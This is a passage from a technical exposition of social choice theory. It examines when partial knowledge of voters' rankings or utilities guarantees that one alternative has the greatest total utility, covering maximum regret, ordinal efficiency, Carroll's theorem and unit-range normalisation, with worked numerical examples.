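Finding the lowest value of u(x) − u(y) under these inequalities is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022) applies this method to a single decision-maker. The test finds the maximum of B's utility minus A's utility, and the person must prefer A to B exactly when that maximum is negative.

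If the compatible set is bounded and includes its edges, the minimum occurs at one of its corners, or extreme points. With only two unknown utilities, u(x) and u(y), the set is a polygon. The difference u(x) − u(y) changes at a constant rate along any straight line, so one can move from any point in the polygon to an edge, and then along that edge to a corner, without increasing the difference. The same reasoning applies with more alternatives, where the set has more dimensions. *Value of agreement in decision analysis* (2020) notes that examining only the extreme points is also enough to identify the options that no other option dominates.

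Some evidence does not fit into one linear program. For example, if a voter says only that their favourite is either x or y, the compatible set may have a gap in the middle. The observer can solve one program assuming x is the favourite and another assuming y is, and take the lower result.

Worst cases are easier to calculate for total utility than for some voting rules, because total utility is the sum of the voters' individual contributions. Lu and Boutilier (2020), in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, show that when voters have given only partial rankings, calculating the worst case is computationally intractable for Copeland's rule, which scores candidates by their head-to-head victories.

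### Bounds on utilities and bounds on differences

Suppose an observer has separate bounds on two voters' utilities, measured in the same unit.

| Voter | Utility of x | Utility of y | Least gain from x rather than y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 9 | 2 to 5 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| 2 | 3 to 6 | 4 to 7 | 3 − 7 = −4 |
| Sum | 9 to 15 | 6 to 12 | −3 |

Each voter's least gain is the lowest possible utility of x minus the highest possible utility of y. Separate bounds like these make a linear program unnecessary, as *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) points out for a single user. The minimum lead is −3, so x is not guaranteed to be better than y.

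Now suppose the observer learns that voter 1 gains at least 3 from x rather than y, and that voter 2 loses at most 2. Voter 1's original worst case was (6, 5), meaning a utility of 6 for x and 5 for y. The new information replaces that corner with two others, (6, 3) and (8, 5), where the gain is 3. Voter 2's worst case was (3, 7), and the new ones are (3, 5) and (5, 7), where the loss is 2. The minimum lead is now 3 − 2 = 1, so x is guaranteed better than y.

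The sum W(x) can still be anything from 9 to 15, and W(y) anything from 6 to 12, but low values of W(x) can no longer occur with high values of W(y).

Separate bounds on utilities can show that x is better only if the lowest possible W(x) exceeds the highest possible W(y). Bounds on differences can show this even when the possible ranges of W(x) and W(y) overlap. Any bounds on the utilities of x and y imply a bound on their difference, but the difference can also be bounded without knowing how high either utility is. For example, a person may have no idea what either of two similar flats is worth to them, yet be confident that the one with a balcony is worth slightly more.

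*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) gives an example in which a user must choose among several configurations of a product, two of which share a component that adds between 9 and 17 to the user's utility. The remaining component adds between 2 and 4 to the first configuration and between 0 and 10 to the second. The first can be worse than the second by at most 10 − 2 = 8, because the shared component adds the same amount to both, whatever that amount is. Comparing only the ranges of the totals, which are 11 to 21 and 9 to 27, would give a looser bound of 27 − 11 = 16.

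Simple preferences can also help when the bounds overlap. In *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, Hudson and Sandholm (2002) consider an auctioneer who wants to divide items among bidders to maximize the bundles' total value. The auctioneer has upper and lower bounds on the bundles' values and assumes that nobody is worse off for receiving an extra item.

Suppose two allocations each give bidder 1 a bundle worth between $10 and $50. Based on these bounds alone, bidder 1's bundle could be worth $40 less under the first allocation than under the second. But if the first bundle contains everything in the second plus another item, it must be worth at least as much. If bidder 2's bundle is worth at least $10 more under the first allocation, then the first allocation is guaranteed to have the greater total value. Based on the bounds alone, its total could have been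 $30 lower.

### Why the evidence must link voters' units

All the calculations so far rely on a common unit, which in the auction is money. A rescaling lemma shows that without a common unit, even very detailed knowledge of each voter's utilities cannot establish more than Pareto dominance does.

Suppose that whenever a profile is compatible, multiplying any one voter's utilities by any positive number gives another compatible profile. Then x is guaranteed better than y only if no voter prefers y in any compatible profile.

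To prove this, suppose that voter j does prefer y in some compatible profile. Let d be voter j's loss from x rather than y, and let G be the combined gain of all the other voters. Then W(x) − W(y) = G − d. If we multiply voter j's utilities by t, the difference becomes

G − td.

Since d is positive, this is negative when t is large enough. The new profile is also compatible, and y has the greater sum in it. Therefore x is not guaranteed better than y.

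Under the lemma's assumption, x is guaranteed better than y exactly when x Pareto-dominates y in every compatible profile. This means that in each profile no voter prefers y and at least one prefers x, since the sums would be equal if every voter were indifferent. When the observer knows all the rankings, this condition is ordinary Pareto dominance.

Suppose that the observer in the earlier example, where nine of ten voters prefer x to y, has asked enough questions about lotteries to learn everything about each voter's utilities except the zero and the unit. On one choice of units, each of the nine gains 10 from x rather than y, while the tenth loses only 1. But multiplying the tenth voter's utilities by 91 turns that loss into 91, which exceeds the others' combined gain of 90. The tenth voter would have given the same answers about lotteries on either scale, so the observer cannot rule out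 the larger loss. The observer therefore knows no more about which alternative has the greater total utility than the rankings already showed.

The same difficulty arises when a group gives its members different weights. In an example from *Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information* (2016), three members have weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The first member's utilities for five alternatives are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Each step down this list lowers the first member's weighted utility by 0.245. If the other two members' utilities also lie between 0 and 1, their combined weighted utility can differ by at most 0.02 from one alternative to another, so the group's ranking is the same as the first member's. If the weights can take any positive values, any member might be in this position, so a single member's opposition is enough to prevent a guarantee. The paper also considers a restriction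 that every member has less than half of the total weight.

To establish more than Pareto dominance, the evidence must limit how large one voter's loss could be compared with other voters' gains. Suppose the tenth voter loses at most 1 unit from x, and each of the other nine gains at least 0.2 in the same unit. Their combined gain is at least 1.8, so x must have the greater sum. The limit on the loss would not be enough by itself, because the nine might gain only 0.1 each, or 0.9 in total, which is less than the tenth voter's possible loss.

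This does not require exact comparisons between people. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that earlier writers had mostly assumed that people's welfare was either fully comparable or not comparable at all. He noted that many everyday judgements fall between these extremes and developed a continuum of intermediate assumptions. The lemma shows only that some link between voters' units is needed. How strong the link must be depends on the gains and losses in question.

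### When two sums might be equal

If every voter ranks x above y and the observer knows nothing else, each voter's gain from x must be positive but could be arbitrarily small. The difference W(x) − W(y) is therefore positive in every compatible profile, so x is guaranteed better than y, even though the difference has no minimum and its greatest lower bound is 0.

The general test should therefore use the greatest lower bound in place of the minimum. If this bound is positive, x is guaranteed better than y, and if it is negative, x is not. If the bound is 0, x is guaranteed better exactly when no compatible profile makes the two sums equal.

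Ebadian and colleagues avoid the missing minimum by adopting the looser reading of rankings, which allows ties in utility. Because their utilities are also bounded, the worst case always occurs in some compatible profile. But under this reading, even when all voters rank x above y, the observer has only the weak guarantee that W(x) ≥ W(y) in every compatible profile.

Linear programming solvers also normally treat "greater than" as "greater than or equal to", so if the minimum is exactly 0, one must check whether the profiles in which the sums tie satisfy the strict rankings.

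Salo and Hämäläinen use a condition of intermediate strength, under which one alternative dominates another if its value is at least as high in every case and strictly higher in at least one. The two alternatives may still be equally good in the true profile.

The choice between strict and weak guarantees affects which alternatives an observer can discard. Hudson and Sandholm's procedure removes an allocation if some remaining allocation is provably at least as good. This always leaves an optimal allocation, but it may remove others that are equally good. To find all the optimal allocations, the auctioneer would have to use strict comparisons, which would require more questions.

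### Why every rival needs a separate test

The profile in which x does worst against y may differ from the one in which x does worst against z. A guaranteed winner must therefore pass a separate test against each rival. Suppose that only two profiles are compatible with the evidence, with these sums:

| Profile | W(x) | W(y) | W(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 6 |

The rivals' average is 3 in both profiles, so x always beats it. But y beats x in profile A, and z beats x in profile B, so x never has the greatest sum. Each rival does worse than x in the other profile, so neither is guaranteed to be better than x. An alternative can therefore be certain not to be the best even though no particular rival is certain to be better.

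A guaranteed winner has the greatest sum in every compatible profile, so the observer can pick any compatible profile and find the alternative with the greatest sum. If two alternatives tie for first place, there is no guaranteed winner. Otherwise, the observer only needs to test the leader against each of the other alternatives. With ten voters, three alternatives and separate evidence about each voter, this takes two tests, each made up of ten small minimisations. If the observer already knows that y is guaranteed better than z, one test showing that the leader x is guaranteed better than y is enough, because x is then also guaranteed better than z.

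### Maximum regret

When x fails the test, the observer may want to know how much welfare the group could lose by choosing it. In a given profile, the regret from choosing x is the greatest social welfare of any alternative minus W(x). It cannot be negative, since x is itself one of the alternatives. The maximum regret of x, written MR(x), is its greatest regret in any compatible profile. (If there is no greatest value, MR(x) is the least upper bound.)

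The minimum leads determine each alternative's maximum regret. If L(x, y) is −3, choosing x instead of y could lose up to 3 units of welfare. MR(x) is the largest such loss against any rival, or 0 if no rival could have a greater sum. In the table of two profiles, MR(x) is 1, while MR(y) and MR(z) are both 6. So x has the smallest maximum regret, even though it cannot have the greatest sum. Lu and Boutilier construct a similar example with voting scores, in which a compromise candidate who cannot win has the smallest maximum regret.

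If MR(x) = 0, no rival has a larger sum than x in any compatible profile, so x is certain to be among the best alternatives. Lu and Boutilier call the corresponding candidate in an election a necessary co-winner. When questioning a single decision-maker, *RIGA* (2023) likewise relies on the fact that an option with zero maximum regret must be optimal.

Zero maximum regret does not make x a guaranteed winner, because another alternative might tie with it. If two alternatives both have zero maximum regret, each has at least as great a sum as the other in every compatible profile, so they always tie. A group that wants only the greatest total utility can choose either.

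Maximum regret also doesn't measure how far ahead a winner is, because it cannot fall below 0. In the two-voter example with bounds on differences, MR(x) is 0 even though x leads y by at least 1. Pairwise max regret, as Lu and Boutilier call it, does measure the lead, because it compares x with one rival at a time and can be negative. For x against y it is −L(x, y), which is −1 here.

The rescaling lemma also implies that maximum regret can only be zero or infinite when nothing links voters' units, so that the evidence allows any voter's utilities to be multiplied by any positive number. If some voter might prefer y to x, increasing that voter's multiplier can make W(y) − W(x) arbitrarily large, so MR(x) is infinite. If no voter could prefer any rival to x, MR(x) is 0.

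## What rankings alone can guarantee

An observer who knows only how each voter ranks the alternatives can't compare one voter's units of utility with another's. Multiplying a voter's utilities by a positive number doesn't change that voter's ranking, so by the rescaling lemma, x is guaranteed better than y exactly when x Pareto-dominates y.

### One dissenter is enough

A guaranteed winner must therefore Pareto-dominate every other alternative. If no voter ranks two alternatives equally, this happens only when everyone ranks the same alternative first. If voters may rank alternatives equally, everyone must put the winner first or joint first, and for each rival at least one voter must strictly prefer the winner.

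In the example with ten voters, eight rank x first, but the rankings don't guarantee that x has greater total utility than y or z, because one voter prefers y to x and another prefers z to x. A larger majority would not help, because one voter's loss of 1,000,001 units could still outweigh gains of 1 unit each for a million others.

If the voter who ranks y first moved x to the top, x would Pareto-dominate y and so be guaranteed better than y. But x would still not be guaranteed better than z, because another voter ranks z first. x would be a guaranteed winner only if that voter also moved x to the top. Such unanimity is rare unless voters think alike. If ten voters ranked three alternatives independently and at random, they would all have the same first choice about once in 20,000 elections.

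### Which alternatives might have the greatest sum

Rankings rarely establish which alternative is best, but they do rule out every Pareto-dominated alternative, since whatever dominates it always has a greater sum. Aziz (2015), in *Characterizing SW-Efficiency in the Social Choice Domain*, gives a short proof that rankings rule out no others, because every Pareto-optimal alternative has the greatest sum in some compatible profile. The proof constructs such a profile by making the alternative's advantages huge and its disadvantages tiny.

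Suppose n voters have strict rankings and a is Pareto-optimal. One can construct a suitable profile as follows:

- Give a utility 1 for every voter.
- Give the alternatives a voter likes better than a utilities between 1 and 1 + 1/n, in the right order.
- Give the alternatives a voter likes less than a utilities of 0 or below, in the right order.

For any rival b, at least one voter prefers a to b, because otherwise b would Pareto-dominate a. That voter adds at least 1 to W(a) − W(b). Each of the other n − 1 voters subtracts less than 1/n, if anything, so W(a) exceeds W(b) by at least 1/n.

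The same profile works against every rival at once. So with rankings alone, an alternative is certain not to be best only if some single rival is guaranteed to be better. Other kinds of evidence can rule out an alternative as best even when no single rival is guaranteed to be better, as in the earlier table of two compatible profiles.

In the ten-voter example, y can have the greatest total utility if one voter gives it a large enough advantage. In the table below, everyone's utilities are 2, 1 and 0, as in the Borda count, except that the voter who ranks y first gives it 20.

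| Number of voters | Ranking | Utility of x | Utility of y | Utility of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | x, z, y | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | x, y, z | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | y, x, z | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | z, x, y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum over all ten | | 18 | 24 | 6 |

Here y has the greatest total utility. If y's utility goes back to 2 and z gets 20 from its own supporter, z wins. With plain Borda utilities x wins, so all three alternatives are possible winners.

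The landslide winner might even have the smallest sum. If y's supporter gives it 40 and z's supporter gives it 20, the sums are 44 for y, 24 for z and 18 for x. Anyone who finds such profiles far-fetched must already believe that one person's stake is unlikely to be that much larger than another's, and the ballots provide no evidence for that belief.

The result depends on the strict reading of rankings. Aziz's definition of a consistent profile uses the looser reading, under which even a Pareto-dominated alternative can tie for first place, because every voter might be indifferent among all the alternatives.

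### What rankings imply about lotteries

Rankings contain some information about total utility that comparisons between single alternatives miss. *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy, 2022) gives an example with three voters and six alternatives.

| Voter | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, x, b, y, c, z |
| 2 | b, z, c, x, a, y |
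| 3 | c, y, a, z, b, x |

None of the six alternatives Pareto-dominates another. Voter 1 prefers a to x, b to y and c to z, so voter 1's utilities for a, b and c must add up to more than those for x, y and z. A similar pairing exists for each of the other two voters. Hence W(a) + W(b) + W(c) is greater than W(x) + W(y) + W(z) in every compatible profile. The observer cannot say which alternative is best, but knows that choosing at random from a, b and c gives a greater expected total utility than choosing at random from x, y and z.

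To find all such guarantees, we need to know when a ranking determines which of two lotteries a voter prefers. Suppose the voter's preferences satisfy expected utility theory, and let a₁, a₂, …, aₘ be the alternatives from best to worst. Let Pₖ(p) be the probability that lottery p selects one of the voter's top k alternatives, and let gₖ = u(aₖ) − u(aₖ₊₁) be the gap between neighbouring alternatives. The difference in expected utility between lotteries p and q is then

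u(p) − u(q) = g₁[P₁(p) − P₁(q)] + … + gₘ₋₁[Pₘ₋₁(p) − Pₘ₋₁(q)].

With a strict ranking, the gaps can be any positive numbers. If no bracket is negative, p is at least as good as q whatever the gaps are, but if some bracket is negative, a large enough gap at that point makes q better. The lottery p **stochastically dominates** q for a voter if no bracket is negative and at least one is positive. This means that for every k, p gives the voter at least as high a chance as q of getting one of their top k alternatives, and for some k it gives a higher chance.

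*Universal Pareto dominance and welfare for plausible utility functions* (Aziz, Brandl and Brandt, 2015) illustrates this with a voter who ranks a first, b second and c third.

| Lottery | Chance of a | Chance of a or b |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 chance of a, 1/3 chance of c | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| b for certain | 0 | 1 |
| 2/3 chance of b, 1/3 chance of c | 0 | 2/3 |

The first two lotteries both stochastically dominate the last. But neither dominates the other, because the voter's preference between them depends on b's utility. If a has utility 1 and c has utility 0, the voter prefers getting b for certain when b's utility is above 2/3, and the gamble between a and c when it is below.

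The rescaling argument also works for lotteries. A lottery p is guaranteed a greater expected total utility than a lottery q exactly when p is at least as good as q for every voter, under all utilities compatible with that voter's ranking, and p stochastically dominates q for at least one voter.

A lottery is **ordinally efficient** if no other lottery is guaranteed better in this sense. Bogomolnaia and Moulin introduced the idea in *A new solution to the random assignment problem* (2001) for problems in which each person receives one object, such as a house or a school place. Each alternative is an assignment of objects to people, and everyone cares only about their own object.

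A lottery can fail this test even if it selects only Pareto-optimal alternatives. In another example from Echenique and colleagues, five voters approve or disapprove of each of four alternatives.

| Alternative | Voters who approve |
|---|---|
| a | 1, 3, 4 |
| b | 2, 5 |
| c | 1, 5 |
| d | 2, 3 |

All four alternatives are Pareto-optimal, because none is approved of by all of another's supporters and at least one more voter. Tossing a coin between c and d gives voters 1, 2, 3 and 5 an even chance of an alternative they approve of, but voter 4 has no chance. Tossing a coin between a and b gives all five voters an even chance, so it is guaranteed to be better.

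This is a problem for random serial dictatorship, a widely used procedure in which voters, in random order, each narrow the choice to their favourites among the remaining alternatives. The result is d if voter 2 goes first and voter 3 second, and c if voter 1 goes first and voter 5 second, so both have a positive probability. Every possible result is Pareto-optimal, but moving an equal amount of probability from c and d to a and b would help voter 4 and hurt nobody.

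### McLennan's theorem

The coin toss between c and d is never optimal. A lottery has the greatest possible expected sum only if every alternative it might select has the greatest sum, so c and d would have to tie for first place. They can never do so, because in every compatible profile W(a) + W(b) exceeds W(c) + W(d) by the amount voter 4 gains from an alternative they approve of. Either c or d might still have the greatest sum alone.

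Bogomolnaia and Moulin conjectured that every ordinally efficient random assignment has the greatest expected sum in some compatible profile. McLennan (2002) proved this in *Ordinal efficiency and the polyhedral separating hyperplane theorem*. The converse also holds, because if a random assignment maximises the expected sum in one compatible profile, no other can have a greater expected sum in all of them. A random assignment is therefore ordinally efficient exactly when it is optimal in at least one compatible profile.

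In *Ordinal efficiency under the lens of duality theory*, Athanassoglou (2010) showed how to construct the required utilities with a linear program. Suppose three people each have an equal chance of receiving a, b or c. Person 1 ranks them a, b, c, person 2 ranks them b, c, a, and person 3 ranks them c, a, b. Giving everyone their first choice would raise each person's chance of getting their favourite by 2/3 and their chance of getting one of their top two by 1/3. These increases total 1 for each person and 3 altogether.

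The linear program finds the greatest total improvement of this kind that leaves nobody with a stochastically worse lottery. An assignment is ordinally efficient exactly when that total is 0. Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, whose solution assigns a number to each constraint. When the total is 0, these numbers can serve as the gaps between each person's successive utilities. Each gap is at least 1, so the utilities match each person's ranking, and the original assignment maximises their sum.

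In the ten-voter example, ordinal efficiency rules out no lottery. If y's supporter and z's supporter each have utility 14 for their favourite, and all other utilities are as in the Borda count, then x, y and z each have a total utility of 18, so any lottery over the three is optimal. Echenique and colleagues show more generally that every lottery over Pareto-optimal alternatives is ordinally efficient exactly when some compatible profile gives all those alternatives the same total utility. According to Aziz, Brandl and Brandt, such a profile always exists when there are three or fewer alternatives, so the example with c and d needs four.

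### Carroll's generalisation

A school district that asks families only for their top few choices knows less than their complete rankings, while an observer who has seen people choose between lotteries might know more. To cover both cases, *An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences* (Carroll, 2010) replaces each ranking with a set Uᵢ of plausible utility functions for voter i. One lottery dominates another if, for every choice of one plausible function per voter, it is at least as good for every voter and better for at least one.

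Carroll's theorem requires a finite number of alternatives and puts two conditions on each non-empty set Uᵢ. The set must be convex, which means that any weighted average of two plausible functions is also plausible. It must also be relatively open, which means roughly that it includes none of its boundary. Strict rankings satisfy both conditions. The theorem is that if no lottery dominates L, there are plausible functions uᵢ and positive weights λᵢ for which L maximises

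λ₁u₁(L) + … + λₙuₙ(L).

This is equivalent to L being Pareto-efficient among lotteries for those utility functions.

The weights make no difference when the observer knows only rankings. Multiplying a voter's utilities by λᵢ gives another compatible utility function, so L also maximises an unweighted sum in some compatible profile. The weights matter if the evidence fixes the voters' scales. Suppose the observer knows the exact utilities of the three voters in the first example. A set of one function is convex and relatively open, so the theorem applies, and no lottery dominates x. But x has the greater weighted sum only if the weights are unequal, such as 10 for voter 1 and 1 for the others. The unweighted sum is greater for y, so x is not a possible winner.

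If no lottery dominates L, then for each rival there are plausible utility functions under which the rival is no improvement on L. The theorem is hard to prove because these functions may differ from one rival to the next, and Carroll has to find one set of functions and weights under which no rival is an improvement.

The proof treats a lottery as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the alternatives. A utility function is also a list of numbers, one for each alternative, and expected utility is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Let S be the set of all positively weighted sums of plausible functions, and let O be the set of all functions for which L is an optimal lottery. If S and O share a member, the theorem holds.

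Suppose they have none. Both sets are convex, so a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in any number of dimensions, separates them. It provides a direction d such that moving in that direction never lowers the value of any function in S and never raises the value of any function in O. There are now two cases:

- **One can move from L in direction d and still have a lottery.** The new lottery is at least as good as L under every function in S. Because it does not dominate L, some function in S must give both lotteries the same value. Since S has no boundary points, one can adjust that function slightly so that moving in direction d lowers its value, which contradicts the choice of d. (Carroll deals separately with the case in which no such adjustment is possible because every function in S is indifferent to d.)
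- **Any move from L in direction d leaves the set of lotteries.** A second hyperplane then separates the lotteries from that direction. It provides a function for which L is optimal but which increases in direction d. This function belongs to O, so it too contradicts the choice of d.

Both cases are impossible, so S and O must have a member in common.

Carroll gives a counterexample for each condition, and each needs only one voter. Suppose we know only that the voter is not indifferent between a and b. The set of possible utility functions isn't convex, because averaging a function that favours a with one that favours b can produce indifference. No lottery dominates a fair coin toss between a and b, since any other lottery makes one alternative less likely and the voter might prefer that one. But the coin toss is never optimal, because the voter would rather have their favourite for certain.

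Convexity also explains the earlier table of two profiles, where the sums for x, y and z were 5, 6 and 0 in one and 5, 0 and 6 in the other. If their average were also a compatible profile, its sums would be 5, 3 and 3, and x would be a possible winner after all.

To see why relative openness is needed, suppose the voter either prefers b to a, or is indifferent between a and b and prefers c to both. Choosing a for certain is never optimal, because b is better in the first case and c in the second. Yet no lottery dominates it. A lottery that might select c is worse than a for a voter who prefers b to a but considers c bad enough, and a lottery over only a and b is no better than a for a voter who is indifferent between them. The example works because the plausible functions include the boundary where a and b are equally good. Carroll shows that relative openness is unnecessary if every other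 lottery is strictly worse than L for some voter under some plausible function.

When there are infinitely many alternatives, an undominated choice need not be optimal for any plausible utility function. Let the alternatives be all the numbers t from 0 to 1, and let the voter's utility be αt − βt² for unknown positive α and β. Choosing 0 gives utility 0. No lottery dominates this choice, because any other lottery has negative expected utility when β is large enough. But for any α and β, a small enough positive t has positive utility, so 0 is never optimal.

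### Voters who do not maximise expected utility

People's choices between gambles often violate expected utility theory, and Aziz, Brandl and Brandt extend Carroll's theorem to many such cases. They use a function φ(p, q) to measure how strongly a voter prefers lottery p to lottery q. The function is linear in each lottery and changes sign when the two are swapped. It allows a voter to prefer p to q, q to r, and r to p, which is impossible if each lottery has its own utility and the voter prefers the one with the higher utility.

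Their example is an unpleasant task that Alice might do (a), Bob might do (b), or nobody might do (c). Alice prefers b to a as strongly as she prefers c to a. Her preference between b and c is weaker, and its direction is unknown. Expected utility theory would require her to be indifferent between b and c. The more general functions allow φ(b, a) and φ(c, a) to equal 1 while φ(c, b) is any number between −1 and 1. Alice's preference for c over a coin toss between a and b then has strength ½ + ½φ(c, b), which is positive. The same holds for Bob, so leaving the task undone dominates the coin toss even though neither person's preferences are fully known.

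Aziz and colleagues prove that, for convex and relatively open sets of such functions, a lottery is undominated exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of the voters' functions for some plausible choice of those functions. They also show that a computer can efficiently check whether a lottery is undominated and, if so, find functions that make it optimal, provided that linear conditions define the sets.

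### Possibly optimal is not certainly optimal

The theorems of McLennan and Carroll, and the extension by Aziz and colleagues, show which choices are optimal under at least one possible utility profile. They do not imply that this profile is the true one, or even a likely one, so they do not show which choices must be optimal.

*Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* (Heo, Manjunath and Alva, 2026) gives an example in which three people all rank three objects in the order a, b, c. Person 1 has an even chance of a or c. Each of the others has a 1/4 chance of a, a 1/2 chance of b and a 1/4 chance of c. This assignment is ordinally efficient. If all three people have the same utilities, every assignment of the objects has the same total utility, so no other assignment is better than this one.

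But suppose everyone values a at 1 and c at 0, while person 1 values b at 0.9 and the others value it at 0.1. Everyone would then be better off if person 1 got b and the others tossed a coin for a.

| Person | Expected utility under the original lottery | Expected utility under the new lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1.1 | 1.9 |

Heo and colleagues argue that a planner who knows only rankings should want an allocation that is Pareto-efficient for every compatible profile. They call this unambiguous efficiency. Allan Gibbard studied a similar requirement for voting in 1977. Unambiguous efficiency is much more demanding than efficiency for just one compatible profile. When people receive objects by lottery, for example, no two people can both have a chance of getting the same three objects.

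Even this stricter test does not identify the alternative with the greatest total utility. In the ten-voter example, x, y and z each pass it when chosen with certainty, because each is some voter's unique first choice and any other lottery would make that voter worse off. All three choices are Pareto-efficient in every compatible profile, but none is a guaranteed winner.

### Choices that are optimal in more profiles

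Doğan, Doğan and Yıldız (2018), in *A New Ex-Ante Efficiency Criterion and Implications for the Probabilistic Serial Mechanism*, compare lotteries by the sets of compatible utility profiles in which they have the greatest expected total utility. One lottery dominates another in social-welfare terms if its set includes every profile in the other's set and at least one more. A lottery is social-welfare efficient, or SW-efficient, if no other lottery dominates it.

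Few lotteries that involve any randomness pass this test. In the ten-voter example, a coin toss between x and y is optimal only when x and y tie for the greatest sum. Choosing y for certain is optimal in all of those profiles and in others, such as the one with sums of 18, 24 and 6. So choosing y dominates the coin toss, and so does choosing x. Aziz proves that in voting generally, a lottery is SW-efficient exactly when it selects only Pareto-optimal alternatives and every voter is indifferent among the alternatives it might select. If no two alternatives are equally good for every voter, the only way to pass the test is to choose a single Pareto-optimal alternative for certain. Doğan and colleagues had already proved this for assigning objects to people with strict preferences, in a 2015 workshop version of their paper.

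This doesn't help a group choose between x and y, because each is optimal in profiles where the other is not. It also doesn't show that tossing a coin is unwise, because the criterion depends only on whether a choice is exactly optimal, not on how far it falls short. When the sums are 18 for x and 24 for y, a coin toss gives an expected total of 21, which is better than choosing x. A group that wants to limit its possible loss may therefore have reason to use a lottery that is not SW-efficient.

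People also use lotteries to be fair. Doğan and colleagues conclude that when fairness requires randomisation, using as little of it as possible is best for social welfare. They apply this to the probabilistic serial mechanism, in which people "eat" shares of their favourite remaining objects at equal speed. The share someone eats of an object becomes their probability of receiving it. In their example, person 1 ranks the objects a, b, c, person 2 ranks them a, c, b, and person 3 ranks them b, c, a.

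| Person | Probabilistic serial mechanism | Alternative with less randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a: 1/2, b: 1/4, c: 1/4 | a: 1/2, b: 1/2 |
| 2 | a: 1/2, c: 1/2 | a: 1/2, c: 1/2 |
| 3 | b: 3/4, c: 1/4 | b: 1/2, c: 1/2 |

Under both assignments, each person's own lottery is at least as good for them as anyone else's, for any utilities compatible with their ranking. The alternative dominates the mechanism's result in social-welfare terms because it is optimal in more profiles. But person 3 is certainly worse off under it, because their chance of getting b, their favourite, falls from 3/4 to 1/2. Person 1 gains that 1/4 chance of b in place of c. The alternative has the greater total utility only if person 1 cares more than person 3 about getting b rather than c, and the rankings don't determine whether that is so.

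## What a common scale for every voter adds

A common scale limits how much a dissenter can lose. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, nobody can lose more than 1 when x is chosen instead of y. But guaranteeing that x has the greater total utility also requires a lower limit on how much some of the other voters gain, and only one of the two usual scales provides it.

The unit-range scale is the 0-to-1 scale of relative utilitarianism. On the unit-sum scale, each voter's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1. In *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, Aziz (2019) notes that such scales are standard in computational work on voting and collects arguments for using them. The conditions below apply to an observer who has already accepted one of the scales.

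### The unit-range condition

Suppose a voter strictly ranks m alternatives. The minimum lead is easiest to find if we start with the looser reading of rankings, which allows ties in utility. The compatible set then has m − 1 corners, one for each whole number k from 1 to m − 1. At corner k, the voter's top k alternatives have utility 1 and the rest have utility 0.

Every other compatible utility function is a weighted average of these. For example, utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 are 0.3 times (1, 0, 0) plus 0.7 times (1, 1, 0). The weights are the gaps between neighbouring utilities, and they add up to 1 because the utilities fall from 1 to 0.

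The corners look like ballots in approval voting, in which voters approve of as many candidates as they like. Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, describe a sincere ballot as a score of 1 for every candidate down to some cut-off and 0 for every candidate below it. A voter's contribution to W(x) − W(y) is lowest at a corner, so it depends on where the cut-off can fall:

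- If the voter ranks x first and y last, every cut-off falls between them, and the contribution is always 1.
- If the voter prefers x to y but does not put them at opposite ends, the cut-off can fall above both or below both. The least contribution is 0.
- If the voter prefers y to x, the cut-off can fall between them, and the least contribution is −1.

Let F(x, y) be the number of voters who rank x first and y last, and let N(y, x) be the number who prefer y to x. Adding the voters' least contributions gives

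L(x, y) = F(x, y) − N(y, x).

So x is guaranteed better than y if more voters rank x first and y last than prefer y to x. This follows from the definitions, and Barrot (2016), in *Sur les aspects computationnels du vote par approbation*, gives the same condition for approval voting. If voters must approve of at least one candidate but not all of them, x is certain to be the only winner exactly when this condition holds against every rival.

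Under the strict reading of rankings, L(x, y) is the greatest lower bound on x's true lead over y, but the lead might never reach it. This matters only when F(x, y) equals N(y, x). In that case x is still guaranteed better, unless every voter puts x and y at opposite ends of their ranking, which gives x and y the same total utility.

In the ten-voter example, x passes the test against both rivals.

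| Number of voters | Ranking | Least contribution to W(x) − W(y) | Least contribution to W(x) − W(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | x, z, y | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | x, y, z | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | y, x, z | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | z, x, y | 0 | −1 |
| Sum over all ten | | 3 | 3 |

Four voters rank x first and y last, and only one prefers y to x. The counts for z are the same. So x is a guaranteed winner and leads each rival by at least 3. Here we can also check the sums directly. Eight voters give x a utility of 1, so W(x) is at least 8. Five voters rank y last and give it 0, so W(y) is at most 5, and so is W(z).

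### What the unit-range scale rules out

Brams and Sanver use the same count to find candidates who cannot win an approval vote. In one of their examples, seven voters rank four candidates.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | b, c, a, d |
| 2 | d, b, c, a |

On a common scale, a is guaranteed to have a greater total utility than d, because three voters rank a first and d last, while only two prefer d to a. This does not follow from the rankings alone, because d is Pareto-optimal. But the common scale does not determine whether a or b has the greater total. With cut-offs that favor a, its total is 5 and each other alternative's is 2, but with cut-offs that favor b, b's total is 7 and a's is 3.

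The cut-offs suit an alternative x best when each voter who ranks x last gives 1 only to their favourite, and every other voter gives 1 to x and everything they like better, and 0 to the rest. Brams and Sanver prove that these cut-offs maximise x's lead over every rival at once. Therefore, if x cannot have the greatest sum, even in a tie, some single rival is guaranteed to have a greater sum than x. The same is true with rankings alone, but not with every kind of evidence.

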